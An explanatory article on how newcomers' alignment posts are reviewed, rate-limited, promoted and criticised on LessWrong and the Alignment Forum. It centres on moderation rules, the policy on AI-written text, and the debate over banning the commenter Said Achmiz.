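# Comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as criticism of newcomers' alignment posts

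## How a newcomer's post reaches readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public internet forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for readers of his long series of essays on rationality, called the Sequences. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. One team runs both sites on shared code and data, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

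Much alignment research first appears as posts on these two sites, where commenters do some of the work that referees do for a journal. For a junior researcher, the comments may be the first criticism an idea receives from strangers. Their value as criticism depends on whether someone writes a substantive reply (a comment on a particular claim, step or omission that the author could answer or act on) and whether the thread corrects errors. Correction takes several steps: someone notices a flaw, readers see the objection, the author answers or concedes, and then the post or its readers' beliefs change. None of this can start until readers see the post, and reaching them takes effort for a newcomer, meaning an author with few or no earlier posts on the site and no established name there, whatever their record elsewhere.

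Suppose a master's student has written 2,000 words arguing that a popular method for catching deception in language models, the systems behind chatbots, would fail on a more capable model. She has never posted on either site. She opens a LessWrong account and submits her draft.

### The first reader is a moderator

A member of the LessWrong team reads the first post or comment from every new account before it goes live and decides whether to publish it, a step known as first-post review. The moderators warn newcomers of this on the page where they write their posts. They place LessWrong "somewhere in between a forum and a university or academic journal" and describe a first post as "a bit like an application" to that university. They want an introduction that makes the main point obvious and some sign that the author knows the existing counterarguments. They hold posts about AI to a higher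 standard because they receive so many. They say they would ideally guide each new author individually but do not have the time.

When a moderator asked for comments on this notice in 2023, one user objected that its talk of an application would make people like him spend too long polishing drafts or lead them to discard them. Another user thought the notice was meant to do that. The moderator partly shared the first user's worry, because the people who read such notices most carefully may be the ones whose posts were already fine.

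The team set out its standard grounds for refusal the same year, in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. A moderator ticks one or more boxes, and the author receives a longer explanation of each, sometimes with a personal note. The boxes include:

- low-quality or introductory AI content, with no new point, new evidence or development of earlier discussion;
- failure to address relevant prior discussion, which covers posts that attack a position without showing who holds it;
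- missing basics of rationality as the site understands them, such as making predictions, defining terms and stating uncertainty;
- an introduction that leaves the purpose of a long post unclear;
- muddled reasoning, for instance strange premises without justification, or a misunderstanding of how language models work;
- a crosspost from a personal blog that does not address LessWrong's readers;
- gratuitous offensiveness.

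Moderators now also reject posts because the text might have come from a language model. An author who wrote every word herself then has to message the moderators and convince them that she is a real person.

The student is most likely to run into trouble by missing prior discussion. The site's core readings run to more than half a million words, and much of the argument about AI is in old posts and threads that an outsider has no reason to know. The moderators say that newcomers may question the site's common positions, provided they answer the existing arguments for them. Academic habits may also hurt her. In a rejection notice for AI posts, the team recommends trying again with a short post that makes the author's strongest argument, and concedes that this differs from academic writing, where a comprehensive paper earns credit.

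In 2023 a moderator estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day from new users, against two or three that met the bar, a pass rate of roughly one in five. This was an offhand count over a couple of weeks, and it covered only comments; for posts, the moderator mentioned "a few" rejections a day. More recently, a moderator arguing with a user about AI-written text put the number of obviously AI-written posts at about a dozen a day and linked to twelve from the preceding twelve hours. The moderator said that the team spends 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these posts, or about a minute each. No one on the team seems to have published a newer pass rate, so a newcomer in 2026 cannot work out her chances from these numbers. If her post is rejected, she can expect little criticism, because a rejection involves about a minute of a moderator's attention and a paragraph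 of standard text.

### What happens to rejected posts

Rejected posts and comments go into a public log, which the moderators adopted as a compromise. Before 2023, they could either let a weak first post through or block it, and they disliked both options. If they let it through, readers would vote it down, but only after many people had spent time on it, and it would still appear in search results and lists of posts. If they blocked it, nobody outside the team could tell whether they had judged well, and they admitted that they often disagreed among themselves. An author who disagrees with a rejection can write to the moderators, raise it in the site's monthly open thread, or publish a post about moderation policy. The moderators promised only to listen.

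They also argued that review should make newcomers bolder, since a private note from a moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. It surely does hurt less, but a rejected post is also less likely to get criticism. Readers who dislike a published post might explain what is wrong with it, while few people have a reason to browse a log of rejected ones.

In the summer of 2024, the rejected posts in LessWrong's moderation log included a question about which books to take to a desert island, a "Quantum Web Hypothesis" that its author had developed with an AI over two years, and some thoughts on AI from a person who had been watching an *Avengers* film. The rejected comments included bare praise ("Much Needed Article"), a paragraph in Russian, and a claim that alignment between two different entities is impossible by definition. Most of these were easy to reject. The rejection of somebody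 who was building a job board for AI safety and asked readers whether they would use it looks like a closer call. A user who went through the log when it opened came away with more respect for the moderators, but he also picked out a middling group, mostly fiction and beginners' questions, that he would have welcomed once a month, though not every day. Because it consists mostly of easy decisions, the log can't show how the moderators treat a competent post on an unfashionable line of thought, which is the case that matters to the student.

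### Text written with AI

The student probably used a chatbot at some point. Whether that keeps her post from reaching readers depends on what she used it for, and the rules have become stricter for some authors and more lenient for others.

The moderators adopted *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in 2025 (an LLM is a large language model). It allowed writers to use AI as a research or writing assistant if they added significant value of their own and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes for the student's 2,000. They had to leave out anything they could not verify or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. The moderators have since added at the top of the policy that first-time writers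 may not use any AI text output in their submissions, and that the guidance is for established users only.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* revised the policy in 2026. The moderators conceded that the clause about style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. The new rules define "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and a person's text that a model substantially revised. All of it must go in a marked block whose header names the model. Light editing by a model does not count, nor does code, nor do ideas that the author found with a model's help and then put into her own words. Detection software scores each post for unmarked AI text, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The team lowered that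 threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users, whose posts otherwise go live without review.

If the student asked a chatbot for objections to her argument and wrote up the answers herself, she has followed the rules. If the chatbot rewrote her paragraphs, she needs to put them in a marked block. The moderators call a first post made up largely of such blocks "pretty unlikely" to pass, which is softer than the outright prohibition in the note on the older page. A newcomer would be wise to follow the prohibition.

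The moderators' reason is that they want a post to be testimony. When a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, she should be able to answer, rather than having to admit on rereading that a model wrote the sentence and that she is less sure of it than it sounds. This matters for criticism because a critic who rebuts a claim the author never held has wasted their time.

It is harder to say where light editing ends. Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), described dictating a rough draft, having a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then editing the result. He asked whether four of his widely read posts would have needed marking. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, said they would not. He placed the line somewhere between having a model suggest changes to a few scattered sentences and having it rewrite several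 in a row or add paragraphs. The four posts had also scored zero on the site's detector. Habryka added that authors could write in before publication to ask for an exemption. Anyone can do this in principle, but Nanda is well known and got his ruling from an administrator in a comment thread. The detector may flag an unknown researcher's post before an administrator considers it.

One moderator objected that the blocks should look more like quotations, so that readers skimming the post would not mistake them for its body. He also worried more than his colleagues about how AI text would affect the site's culture. A user who opposed the policy argued that it makes writing harder for people whose first language is not English, and that scrupulous authors will comply while others risk being caught by the detector. The point about language is especially fair for newcomers, since the ban on AI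 text in first submissions makes no exception for translation.

### Votes and rate limits

If the moderators approve the post, it appears on LessWrong, where readers can vote and comment on it. The karma of a post or comment is the weighted sum of its votes. Each user also has a running karma total, which sets the weight of their own votes. A strong vote counts for more than a normal one, and the difference grows with the voter's karma. On comments, readers can also cast an agreement vote, which records whether they agree with the comment and is counted separately from karma.

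Karma also decides how much the student may write. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a moderator described caps on posting and commenting that depend on an author's votes. These were the main ones for new or unpopular authors on 25 January 2025:

| Author's karma | Comments allowed | Posts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Total of −1 or lower | 1 a day | 1 every two weeks |
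| Total of −1 or lower, and −30 on recent contributions from at least five downvoters | 1 a week (counting only the past month's contributions) | 1 every two weeks |
| Total of −1 or lower, and −60 on recent contributions from at least five downvoters | 1 a week (on the same condition) | 1 every four weeks |

"Recent" means the last 20 posts and comments. An older notice for new users lists a limit of one post a week instead of two, and the team has said it will keep adjusting the numbers.

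The moderator who designed the caps wanted them high enough that most people could get started without noticing them, and low enough that a poor commenter could not flood the site before learning its norms. The caps in the first two rows also cover an author's replies under her own post, which matters when she is being criticized. If six people raise objections on the first day, she can answer three. If readers vote her total karma below zero, she can answer one. Correcting errors depends on the author answering objections or conceding them, but the author with the most objections may be allowed the fewest replies. She can put several answers in one comment or edit the post, but neither allows much back-and-forth.

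The designer accepted that the cap for negative karma would sometimes be unfair to people posting in good faith, and compared it to landing in a spam filter, a nuisance that would be over by the next day. But at least one user wrote that he had waited seven days to post his comment, after an exchange in which he had defended his use of AI assistance. He suspected that a single powerful voter could silence anyone. A moderator replied that no single downvote could trigger a cap, since the rules require several downvoters, but agreed that such a harsh limit after one exchange seemed quite bad.

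The designer conceded more to another user, who had complained of being capped after making technical points he considered correct. He said that people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when readers like most of what they say, so the required number may already be there when a single strong downvote triggers the cap. He also admitted that technical comments are hard to judge, because the system has to tell a sound specialist from a crank who sounds like one, and he knew of no simple fix. The team now applies its escalating caps only to users with negative karma, which protects established authors from being capped after a bad week. Newcomers get less protection because they have not yet built up karma to offset downvotes.

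### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The student's post is now only on LessWrong. Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, so anyone else's post or comment appears there only if a member or moderator promotes it, which copies it over from LessWrong. Until a non-member's comment is promoted, it stays on the LessWrong version of the post, so Alignment Forum readers may see an argument without the best objection to it.

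The fullest public account of how this works is a 2021 complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, by a doctoral student whom the moderators had declined to make a member. He researched interpretability and had written a review of 70 recent papers in the field with Owen Shen, who was a member. He applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator for him, who suggested that the two post the review on LessWrong for promotion, but they preferred to use Shen's account. A third application also went unanswered. The student did not learn until April 2021, about six months after he first applied, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team chose to promote them. The review was published under Shen's name with the student as co-author, but because the student was not a member, he could not reply to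 comments on it on the Alignment Forum. When Shen asked again after publication, the answer was still no, and it emerged that nobody on the team was in charge of promotions.

A moderator apologised at length and explained much about membership that the site had not. The team did not reply to applications but used them as information for its occasional rounds of invitations, which went almost entirely to people with a long record of alignment work. Members could promote anyone's posts and comments, so membership was more like a seat on a conference committee than permission to submit a paper. The moderators had considered the applicant and decided that he did not yet meet the bar, though the moderator granted that the team might have a blind spot about his field. The moderator also said that a bug had stopped him from answering comments on his own review, and promised to fix it.

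The argument then moved from one man's membership to what non-members can do. The doctoral student wrote that the system was "mainly a waiting-and-hoping game" for them. They post on LessWrong, and a member may or may not notice, by standards nobody has written down. He wanted a way to ask for promotion and a reason when the answer was no. The moderator replied that posting on LessWrong was much easier than getting into a journal, and that people there would actually answer. The moderator also said that feedback on every item would take two to three full-time staff, and that a bare yes or no would leave authors angrier than before. The doctoral student doubted the last claim, because he thought people who expect one sentence of explanation and get it have less to resent than people who get nothing. He also reported that getting a safety paper into an AI conference, and discussing it with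 researchers there, had been easier for him than getting his post onto the Alignment Forum.

Publishing on LessWrong is far easier than publishing in a journal, even with first-post review, and comments can start the same day. But easier publication does not guarantee that alignment researchers will read a post and point out its flaws, which is what the student in our example wants. Promotion also depends on very few people. One member said in the thread that he had occasionally promoted comments but had never promoted a post other than his own, and the moderator confirmed that a handful of users did nearly all of the promoting.

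The team restricted participation in the Alignment Forum because almost every researcher they consulted said they would not take part in an open forum, given the quality of most discussion on the internet. They tied it to LessWrong because earlier attempts at a separate alignment forum had usually failed for lack of people. This gave the new forum an audience and let outsiders contribute, but it made the system less clear. Another commenter described the likely experience of an academic who follows a link to the Alignment Forum, cannot comment, and has no idea that the same page on LessWrong would accept the comment.

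The moderator's advice was to post on LessWrong and message the team if nothing had happened after a day. The team would say within 24 hours whether they would promote the piece. Only one or two people a month were asking, and he could have handled ten times as many. He also sketched a trial in which non-members would get a submit button, a decision within three business days and a one-sentence reason for any refusal. In a later discussion, a moderator wished that the field, now much larger, had another place to go. The team might rename the Alignment Forum, start a broader one, or close it and let other people fill the gap. These were only ideas in comment threads, and the moderators described the existing procedure in 2021, so a newcomer in 2026 can't count on any of the ideas or on every detail of the procedure. Messaging the team after a day takes little effort, and it is the one step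 in the process that she can take herself.

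## The view that blunt public questioning is what makes the threads useful

Users disagree about how hard commenters should press a newcomer on her post. Some of the longest-standing users think they help her most by asking blunt questions in public and continuing to press for answers. The best-known defender of this view is Said Achmiz, who first commented in 2010. By his own count, he had written over 4,500 comments by 2025, when the moderators banned him, largely because of how he questioned authors. Some of those comments just asked what a word meant, or said "Examples?".

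### What silence says about an author

In 2020 Achmiz argued that authors must always answer simple requests for a definition or an example, and that an author who doesn't "should be interpreted as ignorant". He did not see such requests as attacks. If an idea is sound and only badly explained, the author supplies the missing definition and the exchange ends. The critic has an objection to pursue only if the author doesn't supply it.

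Achmiz softened the rule the same day, saying that an author could answer in a later post, link to an older answer, or endorse someone else's. He thought authors had a duty to answer for the same reason they had duties to give evidence and correct mistakes, which is that authors who accept such duties reach the truth more reliably. In 2023 he also told people to downvote and ignore any comment they expected to be unproductive, including his own. Zack M. Davis, in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), reconciled the two statements by saying that Achmiz believes simple requests for definitions and examples are productive, since a real phenomenon should have examples and a meaningful term should have a definition.

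Suppose a newcomer's post claims that a new training method gives a language model "robust" values. She trained a model on stories about honest characters, asked it 200 questions that tempted it to lie, and got honest answers to 196. One commenter congratulates her. Another asks what would have counted as a failure, and she realises that she never decided, so four lies in 200 could be a success or a failure. She had also tested the model only against tempting questions, while many readers would take "robust" to mean that the values survive further training, or hold when the model could lie without anyone finding out. She can now narrow her claim or run more tests. If she had received only the congratulations, the claim would have gone unchallenged, and the next newcomer might have built on it.

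Achmiz thinks objections like this should come early. Habryka would have preferred them in the site's annual review, when users look back and judge which posts have held up. Achmiz compared early criticism to software design, where teams test rough prototypes on users because testing the finished product comes too late to change anything basic. He wanted commenters to check whether a claim was coherent before a dozen other posts relied on it. A user who agreed about early testing still found most of Achmiz's questions not very useful. He wanted critics to explain why an ambiguity mattered, check the evidence or offer a counterargument, and he compared the bare questions to hunting for loose change on the pavement. Achmiz replied that a question is one part of an evaluation that many commenters build together, and that judging it alone is like comparing a piston with a whole car.

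The evidence that such questions improve posts is mostly testimony. Davis recalls emailing Achmiz about a passage that readers had misunderstood. Achmiz kept rejecting the rewrites until Davis cut his favourite analogy, and Davis thinks the passage became duller but clearer. Another long-time user, who supported the moderators' right to ban Achmiz, found it helpful when drafting posts to imagine Achmiz reading them. If many authors do this, Achmiz contributed more than is visible in the threads. But Davis was an experienced author getting private help from a friend, not a newcomer facing a stranger in public.

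Under Achmiz's rule, readers should also draw a conclusion from silence. Davis defends this as ordinary probability. An author may be busy or may have missed the notification, but authors who have no answer are more likely to stay silent than authors who have one, so silence is some evidence that there is no answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often authors with good answers also stay silent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the author has an answer, and authors without one stay silent 80% of the time. If authors with an answer stay silent 40% of the time, silence raises the chance that she has none from 50% to 67%. If they stay silent 70% of the time, it rises only to 53%. A newcomer may well be closer to the second case, where "ignorant" is far too strong a conclusion, because the site may allow her only three comments a day and she may not know that anyone expects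 a reply.

If readers do judge silence, ignoring a question hurts the author. *Obligated to Respond* (2025) makes this objection to commenters who think their comments place no burden on an author because she is free not to answer. One user replied that he seldom answers comments and has never seen any harm come of it. Another thought that a sizeable part of the audience would judge the exchange lazily or wrongly. Davis accepts the harm to authors. He regards an author's status as what other people believe about her, so publishing always puts it at risk.

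### Davis's essay and Vaniver's answer

In his essay, Davis bases his main argument on two descriptions of LessWrong that Habryka says he often hears from users. Some say the site forces authors to get their arguments in order. Others say posting there is unrewarding, because commenters tear apart some incidental detail and act superior about it. Habryka thinks both are right. Davis says the site can't have the rigor without the unpleasant criticism, because a forum can force authors to argue well only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including details the author considers minor. He adds that the second group never accuses commenters of being mistaken, and infers that commenters seldom misrepresent posts. That inference is weak, because he relies on Habryka's paraphrase of many conversations, which may leave out some complaints.

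A commenter on the essay thought the two sides had different kinds of small objection in mind. If a sum in a proof starts at 0 when it should start at 1, the author wants to know, even if the proof still works. But if someone says she needs to fill her car with gas, it doesn't help to tell her that she means the tank. Davis suspected that many people who complain about the second kind just dislike criticism, and he trusted readers to downvote silly questions. Another user could not remember readers doing this often.

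Habryka had also complained that a question takes far less effort to ask than to answer, so a hostile critic could overwhelm any author. Davis replied that checking a claim is often easier than coming up with one, and that critics who look for flaws do an honest author's checking for her. He thought that votes already correct for the difference in effort, because probing questions rarely earn much karma and thorough answers often do. He added that an author who still couldn't stand a particular critic could block him from her own posts. But an author needs 50 karma to block someone from posts on her personal blog, and 2,000 to do it on posts that moderators have chosen for the front page. Newcomers, who may need this remedy most, don't have enough karma to use it. Davis suggested in a footnote that the moderators could lower or drop these requirements.

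Vaniver, a board member of the organisation that runs LessWrong, had defended the ban, and Davis spends a section of the essay on his argument. In reply, Vaniver denied that he had tried to refute the site's founding values. In his view, the two sides weigh the same things differently. Davis and Achmiz give no weight to some harms of criticism, such as hurt feelings, while he and Habryka think a forum has to count them. His example was the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in seventeenth-century England, whose members cared about manners because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. He admitted relying mainly on one historian.

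Davis, who said he was no specialist in the period, had thought the society succeeded because of the experimental method, and he cited its motto, to take nobody's word for anything. He agreed that feelings should count for something, but feared that people who talk about trade-offs use them as an excuse to stop trying to meet the ideal. A third commenter, who had read some of the original sources about twenty years earlier, said the society's etiquette made it possible to ask a gentleman how he had done his experiment, or to report a different result, without questioning his honour. On this account, which falls between the other two, manners mattered because they made checking easier.

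Vaniver granted that everyone gains when authors welcome hard questions, but objected that Achmiz demanded this attitude without doing anything to produce it. He thought Achmiz's style might work well among people who already had the attitude, but would not give it to anyone else. Davis believes that people can train themselves to take criticism, and quotes a younger Vaniver who was proud of having done so. Davis may be right, but newcomers have had the least practice on the site, and may get their first blunt question before they have seen other authors treat one as routine.

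### What a critic has to gain

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor, defended low-effort criticism for a different reason when the moderators announced the ban. A reader may see what looks like a fatal flaw in an average post by someone with no great reputation, but suspect that the author has an answer. If the reader writes up the objection and is right, people soon forget both the post and the comment, but if he is wrong, the post stays popular and his mistake stays visible beneath it. Either way, he has spent time and may have annoyed the author. Asking a quick question is less risky, but Wei Dai said he rarely did even that any more. He predicted that discouraging low-effort objections would produce "less criticism not better criticism".

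He also thought that readers learn things from a weak objection that they wouldn't learn from a post with no comments. They learn that at least one person looked the post over and, without much effort, found nothing worse. They also see from the author's reply how she treats possible flaws in her ideas.

People have the least incentive to criticize newcomers' posts. Wei Dai expected that Yudkowsky's posts would always attract critics, because anyone who finds a real flaw in one gains standing, whereas a critic gains little by refuting an unknown student.

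Habryka answered that writing posts is thankless too, and that he and other frequent critics comment more when they don't expect a war of attrition. He said he likes to criticise posts by several authors, among them Scott Alexander, Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt, because he usually learns something, may correct the record and gets credit for it. All three are well known, so they are weak evidence that anyone has a reason to criticise a newcomer.

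Wei Dai said that people may read a good post for years and remember who wrote it, while a comment that refutes a post is forgotten along with it. Habryka largely agreed, but said that the site now did more for critics. Its front page shows popular comments, which at the time included a critique with far more karma than the post it answered. He also encourages people to turn strong objections into posts, citing the site's second most upvoted post at the time, which sets out agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. A critic benefits from either option only if the objection interests many readers, which is less likely when it answers a newcomer's post. Another commenter thought that the list of popular comments also favours remarks that merely sound right, and tempts people to read the comments before the post.

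One user said that he already got enough credit for criticism and that the ban would hardly change what he did. He listed critical comments that had earned him about 70 karma each, and one that had led to the offer of a roughly $700 bounty. Most had taken a lot of work. But if an objection might be wrong and would take up the author's time, he expected to downvote the post and move on. A newcomer would then get a lower score without an explanation, which is close to what Wei Dai predicted. Another user reported replacing a question with a comment that the author wouldn't need to answer, partly because of what Habryka had written about people who only ask questions. These are two people's accounts, and neither Wei Dai nor Habryka gave a count of critical comments.

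### What its defenders need to show

Defenders of blunt questioning need evidence that it exposes real flaws, and Achmiz proposed a way to get some. Habryka had compared him to someone in a mathematics seminar who keeps interrupting with questions that are easy to answer. Achmiz replied that the comparison holds only if his questions were easy to answer too, and invited readers to go through all his comments asking for examples and count how often someone readily gave them. He gave no figure himself. The count would be worth making, but a low figure could mean that the authors had no examples or that they chose not to reply. To find out which, someone would have to look for the missing examples, preferably treating newcomers' posts separately.

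Defenders of blunt questioning also need to show that the authors it repels are few, or would have contributed little. Achmiz doubted that anyone capable of useful work would leave over a commenter who was unpleasant but never abusive. Davis says that people who care about the truth want others to question them, and that a site which bans such a critic selects for people who don't care. Both dispute Habryka's claim that Achmiz put off many of the site's top authors, because they checked and found that some of the authors he named had no such complaint. Achmiz compared this to a woman who says she has seen white ravens and then points to a black one, which should make her listeners doubt her other sightings.

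But that dispute is about established authors, whom anyone can ask. If a student reads a few of these threads and decides not to submit her draft, nobody knows to ask her or can tell whether the draft was any good.

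## The view that unchecked criticism drives good authors away

Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, thinks that losing good authors to unchecked criticism could kill the forum. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he announced a three-year ban on Achmiz and argued for limiting some kinds of criticism. In almost every one of the previous seven years, he had spent around a hundred hours trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. He believed that Achmiz's style might have ended worthwhile conversation on the site if nobody had pushed back.

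### How a thread wears an author down

Habryka describes a sequence that he says recurs in threads with Achmiz. The newcomer who claimed that her training method gave a model "robust" values might go through it like this. A commenter asks what would have counted as a failure. The question may be innocent, but it implies that she has been careless, and ignoring it would make her look bad. She writes a long answer, and the commenter says that it is confused or that it proves his point. She tries again, and he hints that her difficulty answering confirms what he suspected. Another reader asks what standard he is judging her by, and he says that he isn't judging anyone, only discussing the post. By now she doubts her own reading of the exchange and feels that many people on the site hate her, so she gives up. "You probably don't post again," Habryka writes. If someone complains to the moderators,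 another hundred comments may follow about whether they should ever ban anyone, and she feels guilty about that too.

Habryka calls this a simplification and says that many threads go better. He doesn't say how many authors stopped posting after such an exchange, so "probably" is his own judgment.

One of his examples is a 2018 thread under a post about teaching by Benjamin Hoffman, who writes on the site as Benquo. Hoffman had complained that conventional teaching has no connection to how students get through their daily lives, and that it doesn't resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two complaints side by side and added only "Hm." He later explained that he considered adventure stories a poor model for teaching practical skills. The post had explained yeast as an example of good teaching, and Hoffman said a reader could now make hard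 cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions as evidence that the naive method gives poor results. Hoffman eventually stopped replying and planned to delete similar threads in future. In a comment on Hoffman's post about the dispute, *Three missing cakes or one turbulent critic*, Habryka guessed that fights with Achmiz had played some part in Hoffman's leaving the site.

In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis objects that Habryka never considers whether Achmiz was right about the cider. Habryka also says that Achmiz did little of the thinking in that thread, but Davis found that Habryka had called a 750-word comment by Achmiz there "a great comment" at the time and suggested turning it into a post. So the example supports only part of Habryka's case. The exchange exhausted an author, but the criticism had content and may have been useful to readers who wanted to make cider.

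### The cost of answering

Habryka's explanation begins with the difference in effort between criticizing a post and defending it. A critic can ask a question, leave whenever he likes, and never say whether the answer satisfied him. The author usually feels she has to respond, because everyone who reads her post can see the objection. Habryka guesses that an answer most readers would accept takes about five times as long to write as the comment that prompted it.

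Suppose a newcomer's post receives eight critical comments that each took ten minutes to write, or 80 minutes in total. If answering a comment takes five times as long as writing it, she needs six hours and forty minutes to answer them all once. If every critic then writes another ten-minute comment, she needs the same amount of time again. If her karma is below 5, she can post only three comments a day, so the first round lasts until the third day unless she combines her answers.

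The ratio is a guess, and Habryka doesn't explain how he arrived at it. She would need two hours and forty minutes if an answer took only twice as long as a comment, and more than thirteen hours if it took ten times as long. She can save time by answering only the objections that matter, but she may find it hard to tell which ones readers expect her to answer.

Habryka accepts that the imbalance does little harm among people who trust each other, and worries mainly about hostile critics. Davis replies that checking a claim is often easier than coming up with one, which points to a limit in what the ratio can show. A question that exposes a fatal flaw and a question that exposes nothing may both take ten minutes to write and fifty to answer, so we can't use the ratio to decide which criticism the site could do without, even though it shows that criticism takes up a lot of authors' time.

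Habryka also thinks an online forum is bad at noticing who wastes other people's time. People in a seminar remember who keeps asking questions that lead nowhere, but forum readers come and go, and few follow one commenter across many threads. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, explained the problem in 2023 with a scale from 0 to 10. If people only react to behaviour that rates at least a 3, they will overlook someone whose comments each rate 2.5, even though the comments add up. Arnold also thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good. If he was right about the accumulation, it's no surprise that some readers saw nothing in Habryka's examples that deserved a ban. But a charge based on accumulation is also hard to check, because a sceptical reader would have to go through years of threads.

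### Two ways for a forum to fail

Habryka wants to keep LessWrong from drifting into either of two conditions, one of which he calls the "sneer attractor". There, members tear down other people's work without saying what is wrong with it. Each reader fills in a different complaint, so they appear to agree, and nobody learns to do better. He expects such a forum to die quietly, as fewer people post new ideas, fewer visit to look for them, and the remaining users complain about the surrounding scene.

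The other condition is the "LinkedIn attractor", in which nobody says anything bad about anyone else because all members gain by protecting one another's reputations. Habryka gives the example of doctors who jointly refuse to take part in a trial that would show which of them are most effective. Patients and others who would most like to know have no say in this.

Habryka grants that Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from this second kind of failure. Many users saw Achmiz as standing for the principle that readers are free to judge an author and discuss her work openly, even if it hurts her. Habryka says he cares about this principle too, but he was more afraid of sneering.

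Habryka may be right about the danger, but Achmiz is an odd example of it. Davis points out that sneering, in Habryka's sense, depends on never stating the complaint, whereas Achmiz would explain his at length if asked. Habryka himself says that Achmiz did so in Hoffman's thread. Habryka is more bothered by the contempt that he and others sense in the comments, which Achmiz denies. Davis guesses that Achmiz is simply polite, and avoids personal insults because he thinks they don't belong on a civilized forum.

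### Warnings and rate limits

The moderators had tried milder measures for about eight years. Around 2017 they told Achmiz privately that they would ban him if he didn't change. He said changing wasn't worth the effort and he would rather stop taking part, but he did neither, and they didn't ban him. About a year later they formally warned him that they would suspend him for a month if he had another long exchange in which he asked an author for a lot of explanation and offered little in return. Achmiz told them he couldn't change his style but would stop doing particular things if they gave him specific rules. Arnold recalled that this worked for a while.

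A warning is the moderators' mildest tool, because the critic's comment can stay visible. But a critic may find it hard to know what will prompt one. The guidelines Habryka drew from the case make commenters partly responsible for the subtext many readers find in their words, and let moderators act on a comment's tone without working out exactly which words produced it. Someone with a sound objection may drop it rather than guess whether moderators will accept its tone.

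Habryka says that he could handle disdain if people expressed it openly, so that he could argue with it. But when Davis wrote in July 2025 that the moderators were pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language would get him banned in other threads. Moderators can reasonably allow harsh criticism of a post while forbidding insults against a group of authors. Still, a newcomer who knew only that Habryka prefers open disdain could easily get into trouble by acting on it.

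In 2023, Arnold tried limiting Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. This followed a long conflict between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, a prolific author who wanted the moderators to intervene much more often. The limit was a moderator's decision about one person, unlike the automatic caps on new and unpopular users.

Such a cap doesn't depend on what the critic argues, and three comments are enough to state an objection and follow it up. Arnold thought Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile and the long arguments afterwards did the harm. If so, the cap restricted the harmful comments, but a critic may need those later comments to get an answer when an author dodges the first question. Habryka says that Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the cap ended, then went back to calling for people to condemn authors who had banned him from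 their posts.

### Authors who ban their critics

Since 2018, when the team announced the change in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, authors with enough karma have been able to delete a comment with or without a public notice, delete a whole thread, or ban a user from one or all of their posts. They must first choose a moderation style, "Easy Going", "Norm Enforcing" or "Reign of Terror", so that commenters know what to expect. The team wanted its best authors, including Yudkowsky, to feel safe posting. He was only happy to republish his writing on LessWrong if he could delete comments, and the team acknowledged that this was a big consideration.

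Letting authors moderate their own threads is the easiest tool to abuse, because the author often has the most to lose from a good objection. Wei Dai argued that authors would be judging their critics when they themselves were most likely to be biased. He didn't trust himself to do it, and had more or less committed to deleting only obvious spam. A moderator replied that a banned critic can write his own post, which has a better chance of changing minds than a comment deep in a thread. Wei Dai answered that the ban still makes the criticism harder to find, discourages other critics and hides the fact that the author is ignoring someone.

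Another moderator shared the worry about suppressed criticism but defended the power, because some people are extremely unpleasant to deal with. He knew of one commenter who, he believed, had stolen a lot of money from another. He thought the victim might stop contributing if they had to ask the moderators for help every time.

Achmiz himself called for a public log of deletions and bans when the team announced these powers, and the site now has one. The log only helps people who think to check it, and it hasn't always been complete. One user could see just ten deleted comments and noticed that some old bans were missing. A moderator blamed a recent redesign and promised to fix the log.

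Another proposal was a button that hides a commenter's comments from the author but not from anyone else. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong that Achmiz helped build, already has one. The moderator who had worried about unpleasant people compared it to a group conversation in which one person ignores another while everyone else keeps talking to him. The button would protect sound criticism better than a ban does, because other readers could still see the objection and answer it. But it wouldn't help an author who worries that readers will assume she has no answer if she doesn't reply.

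Davis argues that a site-wide ban on Achmiz was unnecessary because authors could ban him from their own posts. Eight users had already done so. Lucas Gloor, who had found Achmiz's questions off-putting, thought author bans were a good solution. DirectedEvolution, who also disliked his comments, opposed banning users from the whole site for making others uncomfortable.

Habryka answers that Achmiz punished authors for using their powers. After an author banned him in the summer of 2025, Achmiz and others called the author a coward on Achmiz's own page. Davis examined Achmiz's comments about such bans and found them all reasonable. In one, Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of. Authors may well hesitate to ban someone if other users will call them cowards for it. But if the moderators punish people for criticizing bans, it becomes harder to expose an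 author who abuses them.

### The site-wide ban

A site-wide ban stops all of a critic's comments, good and bad, and also takes away his votes. Habryka saw losing the votes as an advantage of a ban, because he suspected that a few heavy voters were distorting threads involving Achmiz.

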